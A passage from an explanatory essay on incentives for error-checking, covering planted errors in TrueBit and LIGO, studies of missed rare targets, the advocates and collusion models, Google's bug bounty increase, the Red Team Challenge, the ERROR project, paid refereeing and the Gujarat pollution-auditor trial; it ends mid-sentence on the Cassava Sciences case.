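A second result is that when checkers earn one amount for passing work and another for catching a cheat, only the difference between the two rewards them for looking. Suppose the journal in the earlier example pays 1,000 for a clean report, or 7,000 *instead* for a confirmed error. A careful checker with a 6% chance of finding an error then expects to gain 6% of the 6,000 difference, or 360, from looking, which is less than the 400 it costs her. If she received a fee whatever she reported, a bounty of 7,000 on top would be enough, because her expected gain from looking would be 420.

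### Planting errors for checkers to find

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered three ways to pay the people who check computations. Paying for each check attracts checkers but doesn't ensure that they look for bugs. Paying for each bug motivates them only if they think there might be one. They therefore chose the third way, which is to offer a bounty and make sure there are always some bugs to find.

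The TrueBit system lets customers hire strangers to run computations. Whoever runs a computation prepares both a right answer and a wrong one. About once in every thousand tasks, the system secretly requires the wrong answer and penalises anyone who submits the right one. A checker who spots this forced error wins a jackpot. Since checkers earn little otherwise, the jackpot must also cover the cost of all the checks that found nothing. If there is one forced error per thousand tasks, and a check costs 400 and never misses, the jackpot must be at least 400,000.

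Jackpots of this size attract fraud, because a person with two accounts could submit a false answer from one and report it from the other. TrueBit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot for a task. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation to fund the checking. They also suspect that checkers will want more for their time than the people who run the computations, because checkers are paid so irregularly.

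A journal could plant errors much more often. If 40% of the papers sent to checkers contained an error, the bounty in the first example would need to exceed only 1,667 instead of 6,667. The journal would still pay about 400 per check on average, since it would pay smaller bounties more often. But a checker could expect to earn a bounty about once every four checks instead of once every 17, which would make their income much more predictable.

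Planted errors also keep giving checkers a reason to look when authors make fewer errors. Suppose a journal has 100 real papers, ten of them faulty, and adds 50 papers with planted errors, so that 60 of the 150 are faulty. If authors then cut the number of faulty real papers to one, 51 papers are still faulty, and a bounty of about 1,960 is enough. Without the planted errors, the bounty would have to be 66,667. The 50 extra checks raise the cost of checking from 400 to 600 per real paper, and someone also has to invent the faults.

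Checkers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. If every planted error is a wrong number in a table, checkers will learn to read tables and ignore the study design. A journal also has to pay as much for a real error as for a planted one, keep secret which errors were planted until the check is over, and remove every planted error before anyone relies on the paper. The journal can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors the checkers missed.

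Zhao and colleagues propose a scheme for AI training that gives checkers something to find even if no trainer ever cheats, without inserting anything false. The trainer runs a random selection of stages with a different but still valid source of random numbers, so the trained model remains sound. These stages are flags, and a checker earns a payment for each one found. There are two types of flag, and the checker has to say which type it is. A checker who guesses will be wrong half the time, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the reward for a right one. The scheme suits computation, where anyone can repeat a stage exactly, better than it suits clinical trials.

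Other designs don't use planted errors. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the forced errors and jackpots, and instead requires everyone who claims to have done the computation to submit evidence that they ran it independently. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, pay checkers according to how their reports compare with one another, so the system doesn't need the right answer. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) combines rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms.

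### Do people look harder when there is more to find?

Physicists have planted a signal instead of an error. By 2010, no search had confirmed a detection of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. A few members of the LIGO collaboration in the United States and its European partner Virgo were allowed to secretly insert a false signal by moving the detectors' mirrors. Their colleagues knew this might happen, but not when. On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two very dense objects colliding. The physicists nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from roughly the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They analysed it for months, estimated that noise would imitate such a signal at most once in about 7,000 years, and drafted a paper. At a meeting in California in March 2011, the collaboration's leaders opened a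 sealed envelope and announced that the signal had been planted.

The exercise showed that the group could recognise a signal after years of finding nothing. Because any candidate might be real or planted, everyone also had a reason to take each one seriously and not announce it too soon. It is unknown whether the planted signals made anyone look harder, because there was no comparable group without them. Hundreds of physicists spent a lot of time on the exercise, and few journals could ask that of their referees.

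In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Rarity lowers the chance that there is an error to find, which the bounty condition already accounts for, and may also lower the chance that a checker notices one that is there. If a checker's detection rate fell from 93% to 70%, as it did for these volunteers, the bounty would have to rise by another third.

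In some of these misses, people may have pressed "no" by mistake. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that people who see many empty pictures get used to pressing "no" too quickly, and they found far fewer misses when volunteers could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group later used more complicated pictures and still found many misses, even when volunteers could correct their answers.

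The effect also appears among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer, and 50 without, into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Radiologists have strong reasons to find cancer, so poor motivation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

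Planted errors can help with both problems, because they give checkers a reason to look and regular practice at finding something. But people who expect more targets also report more false ones. A mammogram takes minutes to read, while a paper can take days, so the size of the effect may be different for papers.

### One neutral investigator or two advocates

Most journals want their checkers to be neutral. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that two people, each with a stake in one side, may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator.

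Suppose a health agency is reviewing a drug. Evidence of a further benefit would justify wider use, and evidence of a hidden harm would justify restrictions. If the agency learns of both, or neither, it keeps its advice the same. It cannot see how hard anyone searched and can tie pay only to its final decision. If it pays an investigator when the advice stays the same, he has no reason to look. If it pays him when the advice changes, he has a reason to look for one kind of evidence, but he will want to stop once he finds it, because finding the other kind too would leave the advice unchanged and him unpaid.

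The agency can instead hire two advocates, one who is rewarded if the agency expands the drug's use and one who is rewarded if the agency restricts it. Each then has a reason to search for evidence, and neither has to undermine their own case.

Say each search costs 400 and has a 30% chance of finding evidence. An advocate wins if he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which happens 21% of the time, so a reward of about 1,905 is enough to make him search. For a single investigator who has to decide in advance how many searches to make, a second search raises the chance of a change only from 30% to 42%, so he needs a reward of about 3,333 to make both. On average, the agency pays the two advocates 800 in total and the single investigator 1,400. If each search had a 50% chance of success, a second search would not make a change more likely, and no reward for a change would persuade a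 single investigator to make it.

The argument for advocates assumes that the agency cannot pay for evidence directly. If a neutral arbiter can confirm each error, the agency can pay one checker a bounty for every error, and the checker has no reason to stop at the first. The case for advocates is therefore strongest when people disagree about whether a choice was an error at all, as they did over Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting by country.

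Advocates may also hide evidence that helps the other side, a possibility Dewatripont and Tirole consider. This does less damage if the opponent can find the same evidence independently, but in science the author often holds the only copy of the data, as in the Delft case. Two advocates can also strike a deal, or one may have far more money and time than the other.

Every paper already has one advocate, its author. A bounty would supply an opponent with something to gain.

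### Friends and rivals

The people best able to check a paper often know its author. *Collusive and Adversarial Replication* (Bouyamourn, 2024) models what happens when they are also friends. A researcher tests an idea and may report a positive result even if the idea is false. A positive result earns extra credit, but the researcher loses if someone debunks it. A potential replicator then decides whether to pay for a replication, which reveals whether the idea is true. She earns more for debunking a paper than for confirming one. She also shares in the researcher's gains and losses, on a scale from 0 for a stranger to 1 for a close ally.

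Suppose one idea in five is true, a debunking is worth 1, a confirmation 0.5, and a replication costs 0.3. If researchers report every result as positive, then under Bouyamourn's formula anyone whose tie to the author is stronger than 0.375 won't check the paper. In a field with ties spread evenly across the scale, 37.5% of potential replicators would check. If close ties are much more common, only about 5% might. If a positive result earns twice as much as a negative one, researchers are honest when the chance of exposure is above a third, so false reports would be deterred in the first field but not in the one where only 5% check. Making replication cheaper helps in this model but may not be enough, because a friend can decline to expose a paper even if checking it costs very little.

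In the honest outcome, there are no false results to debunk, but all the checkers keep checking because a confirmation is worth more to them than the work it takes. As in the game between the scientist and the colleague, this works only if nobody can claim a confirmation without doing the replication. Bouyamourn also considers randomly assigning some papers to outsiders who must replicate them, which reduces the number of false findings that survive. This avoids relying on friends to volunteer, but the outsiders need a reason to do the replication properly.

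Bouyamourn concludes that larger and more varied fields should check themselves better, because their members have fewer close ties. Kiri and colleagues found that adding checkers can reduce checking, because the checkers share the credit. Both effects can occur at once as a field grows, and we can't tell from either model which is larger.

### When careless papers and careless reviews feed each other

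In the games so far, more bad papers attract checkers because they offer more chances of a reward. Reviewers who earn nothing for finding faults may be put off instead, because bad papers only give them more work.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this second response in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. They are concerned that AI tools can now produce convincing manuscripts with little effort while other AI tools review them superficially, though human authors and reviewers can behave the same way. In the model, authors choose between papers designed to please reviewers and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between a careful assessment and a quick judgement based on easily observed signs of quality. If authors submit more papers designed to please, reviewers have more to read and more reason to judge quickly, which in turn gives authors more reason to write such papers.

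In the main example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of papers designed to please, and quick reviewers have the opposite rates. Papers designed to please take half the resources to produce, so authors begin to prefer them once a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers begin to prefer quick judgements once half the authors have switched. The field settles into either careful reviewing of exploratory work or quick reviewing of papers designed to please. It accepts 65% of papers in both cases, so the number of publications would not reveal a shift from the first to the second. But Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 and an accepted paper designed to please is worth 0.6, so the shift would reduce the scientific value of the accepted work by 40%.

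In this example, a journal can break the cycle by arranging careful, separately funded assessments of more than 75% of papers, or by paying careful reviewers more than they would save by judging quickly when the workload is at its worst. Smaller efforts may protect a healthy field but fail to rescue one already in trouble. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, so 75% is not an estimate of how many papers a real journal would need to audit.

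To reward careful reviewing, the journal must also know which reviewers were careful. A bounty avoids this problem when the paper contains an error, because the checker can point to it. When the paper is sound, a careful reviewer and a quick one may both recommend publication, and the journal needs planted errors or a second check to tell them apart.

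## Does paying for errors find more of them?

A bounty should make checkers look harder once they expect the reward to be worth the extra work. Google ran a rough test of this in 2024, when it raised its rewards for security flaws and then received many more reports of serious ones. In 2020, a group of psychologists paid five people to look for flaws in one of their manuscripts, and then shelved it. The ERROR project at the University of Bern has paid reviewers since 2024 to look for mistakes in well-known psychology papers, but it has completed only a handful of the 100 reviews it planned.

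### Google triples its top reward

Like many technology companies, Google pays outsiders to report security flaws in its software. Anyone can take part, and in 2023 the company paid 632 people from 68 countries. In July 2024 Google raised most of the rewards in its main programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The top reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for flaws in the least important applications stayed the same.

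Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before Google raised its rewards with the six months after. They stopped at the end of 2024 because other companies then raised their own rewards and bug hunters began to use AI tools. They counted only distinct bugs that Google's engineers had accepted as real vulnerabilities, though those engineers work for the company that pays the rewards. They used two smaller Google programmes whose rewards had not changed as a comparison, one for ways to abuse Google's services and one for open-source software.

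The main programme received 35.4 confirmed bugs a month before the change and 48.3 after it, a rise of about 37%. The comparison programmes together received 14.9 a month before and 16.5 after, a rise of 11%.

This doesn't establish that the money caused the rise, since monthly counts vary a lot and may have been climbing already. Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the time of the change. They estimated a jump of 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The response could also have been gradual, since a hunter may need months to find a serious bug, but Wang and colleagues found no change in the trend's slope that they could distinguish from chance.

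The overall rise disappeared when the team excluded bugs in Google's cloud services, which had made up about 40% of the programme, from the total. Google had launched a separate cloud programme with similar rewards in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in some of the extra reports. But a large grant that December drew top hunters away from the rest of the main programme, which could have hidden a real increase there.

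### A stronger response among serious bugs

Google had mainly wanted people to report more of the most important bugs. Its staff grade each bug by the severity of the attack and the importance of the affected system, with Tier 0 for systems of global importance. They also mark reports of exceptional quality as high merit. The number of bugs rose in all of these groups, and the numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs rose much faster than the total.

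Economists measure this response by its elasticity, which here is the percentage rise in bugs divided by the percentage rise in the average payment per bug. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs. For all bugs together, the average payment rose by 177% and the number of bugs by 37%, an elasticity of about 0.2. The Tier 0 rates and payment in the table are calculated from other figures that Wang and colleagues report.

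| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The intervals are wide because serious bugs are rare. The Tier 0 figure is based on about six bugs before the change and 20 after it. For high-merit reports, the data are consistent with anything from a weak response, in which doubling the payment brings about a third more reports, to a very strong one. When the team measured the gap between the trend lines, the jump was statistically significant only for Tier 0 bugs (p = 0.028). It was close to significant for high-merit reports (p = 0.067) but not for severe bugs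 (p = 0.42).

Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters were already finding most of the easy bugs but leaving harder ones alone. The bounty condition predicts this if searching for a Tier 0 bug was not worth the time at the old price. Hunters also seem to have shifted effort away from Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications. Bugs in that tier fell from about ten a month to about seven.

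Some of that shift could come from how reports were labelled. Google's staff graded them, and the published reward table grouped applications under different headings before and after July 2024. Hunters with more money at stake may also have written better reports, which would raise the number marked high merit even if the bugs were no more serious. The elasticities are also less reliable because the average payment depends on which bugs are reported as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although Google had not changed their rewards.

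The averages imply that Google's monthly bill for these bugs rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. Even if the new rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each additional bug cost about $11,500, compared with an old average of $1,507 per bug. This is partly because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway. The higher cost may still be cheap for a flaw that exposes millions of accounts. Wang and colleagues could not tell how many of the bugs Google's own engineers would have found without help. They also counted only confirmed bugs, so their results do not show whether the higher rewards brought more false alarms.

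The gain in serious bugs may not have lasted. The total kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later that year. Hunters may have found the easier ones in the first months, making later searches less likely to succeed. This is only a plausible explanation, because so much else changed in 2025.

### Who found the extra bugs?

Higher rewards could make existing hunters work harder or bring in new ones. Wang and colleagues separated people who had reported to the programme before the change from those who first reported after it. The experienced hunters' share of all bugs stayed about the same as in earlier periods, but they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, so they had evidently been able to find serious bugs before the change.

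After the change, about as many newcomers joined each month as before. Most newcomers never find a confirmed bug, but a small group of those who joined after the change found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had come from Google's other programmes. They may have been working on other companies' software, in which case those companies lost some of the effort that Google gained. The study cannot show whether hunters found more bugs across the industry.

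Wang and colleagues think there are two kinds of bug hunter. Most come across a bug while using a Google product and report it if the payment covers the trouble of writing it up, and a bigger reward barely affects them. Others search for bugs as a serious source of income and go where the pay is best. The team inferred this division from the pattern of reports because it had no information about anyone's occupation.

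### Five people and one manuscript

In 2020, before sending a finished study to a journal, the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors gave it to a red team, a group engaged to find faults in it. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) reports that 22 people volunteered after a call on social media and a blog. The organizers randomly chose five, each for a different kind of expertise, such as statistics, study design or computer code.

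Each member received $200 and had three weeks to examine the manuscript, materials, data and code. The organizers also donated to charity for every critical error that nobody else had reported. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who was not an author of the manuscript, served as arbiter. He had earlier asked people to report errors in his own work without offering a reward. He recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that an anonymous form on his website brought only one submission, which led to a published correction.

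The red team filed 107 reports, and Arslan judged that they contained 18 unique critical issues. Five were major problems that might invalidate the study's inferences, and he valued these at $100 each. The other 13 were minor problems worth $10 or $20. The charity received $660. With the fees, the exercise cost $1,660, or about $92 for each issue that Arslan accepted. Some of the other 89 reports may have been duplicates or sensible suggestions about trivial points rather than false alarms.

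Two of the major problems were limitations of a key experimental manipulation that the authors had not known about. The others were a poorly designed and poorly described calculation of how many participants the study needed, a misreported statistical test and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors put off submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the criticism.

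The charitable donations for errors probably had little to do with this. Red team members told the organizers that the donations were not a strong motivator, and that they were happy to look for problems for decent pay. The organizers had chosen a fixed fee because they feared the team might find very little. They had also considered making the red team members co-authors, but co-authors lose a publication if their criticism keeps the paper from being published.

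One of the five, the doctoral student Tiago Lubiana, worked in bioinformatics and knew little psychology. He was impressed by the manuscript and thought its code was better than most he had seen. Lubiana (2020) writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*, "I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something." He sent 11 reports, mostly on ways to make the code easier to read and check, and Arslan judged one to be a major issue. Lubiana would have earned the same $200 if he had sent none. A fixed fee does not necessarily lead to careless work if the person paying has asked for errors and will read the reports, but it can encourage a checker to report minor problems.

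The Red Team Challenge had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the pay contributed. Unlike most referees, the five reviewers also had the data and code, explicit instructions to find faults, and colleagues with different skills. Five unpaid reviewers with the same advantages might have done as well. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that the approach is feasible.

### A bug bounty for published papers

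ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) is closer to Google's model because the checkers themselves earn more for worse errors. The psychologists Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Arslan set it up to find out what kinds of error occur, how common they are and whether looking for them is worth the cost. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page lists funding of 250,000 Swiss francs from February 2024 to January 2028. For 100 papers, that is 2,500 francs each, before any other expenses.

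Reviewers receive a base fee of 250 to 1,000 francs. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* puts the minimum, for a reviewer who finds nothing, at $285, and the bonus for recommending retraction at $2,835, or about 2,500 francs. Authors must agree to the review. According to Nature, they get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. ERROR decides how serious the errors are after reading the reviewer's report and the authors' reply.

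The earliest review covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on tasks in which people have to hold back a response. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a tenth of the studies that Wessel had surveyed. Poldrack found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some wrongly copied values, but nothing that changed the results. Wessel then asked his trainees to recheck every study. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, he says that they found further mistakes and made a few new ones. He estimated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and never caught it.

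A much more serious case concerned a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues on racial bias and killings by US police. They reported that police killed disproportionately many Black people in regions where white residents scored higher on tests of implicit prejudice, even after accounting for demographic differences. They measured disproportion by subtracting the Black share of the population from the Black share of people killed, but this difference still depends on the Black share of the population. If the Black share of people killed is twice the Black share of residents, the difference is 5 percentage points in a region that is 5% Black but 30 points in one that is 30% Black, although the disproportion is the same.

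The reviewer, Will Lowe, fitted a model that handled population better. In that model, the link with prejudice was no longer significant, but the link with a test of how readily people associate Black faces with weapons remained significant. ERROR's *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* therefore classes the problem as a major error that affects a core conclusion, and recommends that the authors seek a correction. Hehman shared the verdict publicly, and other scientists praised his response in posts that ERROR (2025) circulated. An ordinary referee could have questioned the choice of measure after reading only the paper, but would have needed the data to see how much it mattered.

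Other reports found smaller problems. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* describes moderate errors that affected many of the paper's results, though probably only slightly, and left its core conclusions intact. ERROR also recommended a correction in that case. In *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer repaired some old code and then reproduced the main results, apart from rounding, a typo and some differences in effect sizes. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, on a paper that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, also found only minor errors. A report on a 2019 paper about attitudes to genetically modified food mentions a few probable typos.

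At least six reports have each found some mistake, and one found a major error. They are a poor basis for estimating how often psychology papers are wrong, because ERROR chose highly cited papers and authors who suspected a serious fault in their own work had a reason to refuse. Wessel was an old college acquaintance of Elson's, and the two discussed which of Wessel's papers to use. Wessel picked one he had written alone, so that no former student would be embarrassed. We also don't know what the reviewers would have found for a fixed fee.

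ERROR has fallen far behind its plan. Elson (2025) reported in *The ERROR project*, a letter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that the project had published four reviews as of July 2025. A steady pace would have produced about 35 by then. In April 2026, *Science* reported that the project could not recruit enough reviewers and planned to start a journal to publish their reports.

### Paying ordinary referees

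Journals have experimented with paying referees, but usually to make them faster or more willing to review, not to find more errors. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) describes a trial with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Some had six weeks to report, some had four, and some had four weeks and were promised $100 for meeting the deadline. The money made referees faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their reports or on how many agreed to review. After the payments stopped, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had been given only the four-week deadline.

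The journal *Critical Care Medicine* later offered some referees $250 a report. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) found in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* that about 53% of those offered money accepted the invitation to review, compared with 48% of the others. The quality of the reviews did not differ noticeably.

In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács (2013) ran a laboratory game modelled on peer review and found that referees who received material rewards tended to do worse. They argue that payment weakens the sense of duty that makes people review carefully. However, a game leaves out much of what matters to a real referee, such as interest in the subject and reputation with the editor. The economics trial also found no sign that money had damaged referees' motivation.

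None of these experiments offered a bounty or counted planted errors. Paying referees to finish on time produced timely reports, as expected. The most direct test of the theory would be to randomly offer some referees a fixed fee and others a bounty for the same manuscripts, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Why was it easier for Google?

The rewards are closer in size than they appear from the headline figures. An ERROR reviewer can earn at most about 3,500 francs ($4,000) for one paper, close to the average of $4,175 that Google paid for a bug after the increase. Unlike a bug hunter, the reviewer also receives at least 250 francs even after finding no errors. But Google's top reward is about 25 times ERROR's maximum, and the largest sums attract people who hunt bugs for a living. ERROR's top bounty requires an error bad enough for a retraction, and none of the decisions on Wessel,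 Hehman, Lades, Cikara or Joel recommended one. Most ERROR reviewers can expect the base fee and perhaps a small bonus.

Whether $1,000 is enough depends on who is checking. Wessel thought it could persuade a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year, and Poldrack agreed that a strong enough financial incentive might work. At that salary, $1,000 is about four days' pay, and rerunning someone else's full analysis can easily take longer. A professor at Stanford is unlikely to do it for the money. Poldrack said he took part because it sounded fun.

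When Google raised its rewards, it could also draw on people who already had the right skills and tools and only had to change targets. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, describe hackers who depend on bounties as gig workers with insecure incomes, and commercial platforms now connect them with companies. Hardly anyone makes a living from finding errors in science, so a new bounty cannot draw checkers from another programme. Hussey has begun to train checkers in a master's course at Bern. Lakens and Tiokhin suggested a freelance market where researchers could hire checkers with a good record, but this would need regular customers as well as willing checkers.

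Experts are scarce, but how scarce depends on what the work requires. The Red Team Challenge found 22 volunteers for a single manuscript at $200 each. It could use a bioinformatician who knew little psychology because he had to judge only part of the work. ERROR usually looks for one person who understands both the topic and the methods, has no ties to the authors and will sign a public report on a well-known paper. Splitting the job among several specialists might make recruitment easier, but it would also divide the fee. The Red Team Challenge also had an easier task because it had to fill only one team, once, and the manuscript's authors wanted criticism before publication.

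Another obstacle is that ERROR needs authors' consent, since often only they hold the data it needs. Anyone can look for flaws in Google's public websites without asking the engineers who built them. Elson also thinks psychologists would be less willing to accept the project if it reviewed papers without permission. Only about one author in eight had agreed by August 2024, and at that rate ERROR would have to ask permission to review nearly 800 papers to complete 100 reviews. But consent doesn't explain the whole delay, because 12 more reviews were already under way when ERROR had published only one, and a year later it had published four.

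Academics may also care more about publications than cash. A journal article can count towards a reviewer's job applications and promotions for years, which would be a good reason for ERROR to start a journal. But the red team's members did not think their work deserved authorship, and several saw little value in an academic paper for the careers they wanted. They had answered an advertisement for paid work, though, and researchers looking for a permanent post may choose differently. ERROR already posts its reports as public preprints under the reviewers' names. A journal would give reviewers more formal credit, but it would not protect a junior researcher from a senior author who resents the result.

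## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

ERROR lets authors refuse a review, but those who agree don't choose the reviewer or pay the fee. In many other checks, the party being checked chooses the checker and pays for the work. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt, and AI developers often choose who tests their models. In research, the university that employs a scientist usually investigates complaints about that scientist's work, even though it may have to repay grant money if the complaints are justified.

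A checker chosen and paid by the party being checked can lose business by finding a fault. One alternative is to pay checkers from a central pool of money and have someone else choose them. Another is to let checkers profit when a claim is false. Economists have tested a central pool in a large randomised trial, but on factory pollution rather than research. The evidence on checkers who profit when a claim is false comes from a few prominent cases in American medical research.

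### Inspectors hired by the factories they inspect

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports.

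*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Auditing a typical textile factory properly would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The factories had no reason to pay for full measurements, because they wanted a report that showed they complied, and an audit firm known to be lenient could expect more work. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

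### The Gujarat experiment

In 2009, Duflo and colleagues began a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random from firms that had volunteered, and each factory had to accept its assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

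The researchers also introduced backchecks, in which a second checker independently repeats a sample of the first one's work. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, making unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor could lose money by overstating a factory's pollution as well as by understating it, whereas a payment for each reported violation would have encouraged exaggeration. However, the formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so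 a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too low for another.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at control factories, without warning their auditors. The results were clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, and that 73% were just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

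The backchecks also found more factories with very low pollution than the auditors had reported, so audits under the old system had obscured good performance as well as bad. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to take a proper measurement.

| Result at the end of the second year | Factory hired the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
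|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The last row gives shares of readings, not of factories, and comes from comparing how many readings were within the limit in the audits and in the backchecks. The reform removed about 80% of this false reporting, but the assigned auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit.

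Duflo and colleagues were able to test whether the reform had produced these results by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of factories at once. Comparing each firm's reports across the two groups, they found that firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The same firms therefore reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them and whether anyone would check their work.

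About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty control factories widened the gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

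The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. An accurate report could also bring these factories the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against pollution over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against pollution under 1.5 times the limit.

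### Did the bonus make the difference?

The trial cannot separate the effect of the bonus from the rest of the reform. The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and backchecks together, and a year later added the bonus for every auditor in the reformed group, so no group in the second year had the other three changes without the bonus.

The timing offers weaker evidence. During the first year, auditors in the reformed group reported less pollution each season, probably because factories were cleaning up. Reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump in the control group. This is consistent with auditors becoming more honest when they were paid for accuracy. But the researchers had also just shown each auditor how its first-year readings scored, and had assigned auditors to factories again, including some firms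 that had been too busy to join the first year. These changes could also have contributed to the jump. Backchecks at control factories in the first year would have helped to show whether accuracy jumped along with reported pollution, but the colleges did not take any.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. With higher pay alone, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees, more than the average pay rise of 21,000. With backchecks alone, a lenient firm would still have found it easier to win its next contract. With random assignment alone, the fee might not have covered the measurements, and a factory could still have offered a bribe.

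The results also suggest that checkers paid a fixed fee can do careful work if someone checks it. Assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first season, before there was a bonus or any stated penalty for a poor backcheck. They may have expected the regulator to drop or disqualify them if their readings proved false.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions and an incomplete estimate of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

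### Betting against a drug

A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. Investors who doubt the research behind the company's new drug can therefore profit if others come to share their doubts, so they may be willing to pay someone to examine the research.

Cassava Sciences was testing a drug called simufilam for Alzheimer's disease. Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York, had worked with the company on the underlying science for 15 years. *Blots on a Field?* (Piller, 2022) reports that in 2021 a lawyer for two neuroscientists who had bet against Cassava's shares paid Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, $18,000 to examine the research. Schrag found apparently altered or duplicated images in dozens of papers. Many were Western blots, pictures in which proteins show up as dark bands. The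 lawyer used many of his findings in a petition asking the US Food and Drug Administration to halt the simufilam trials.

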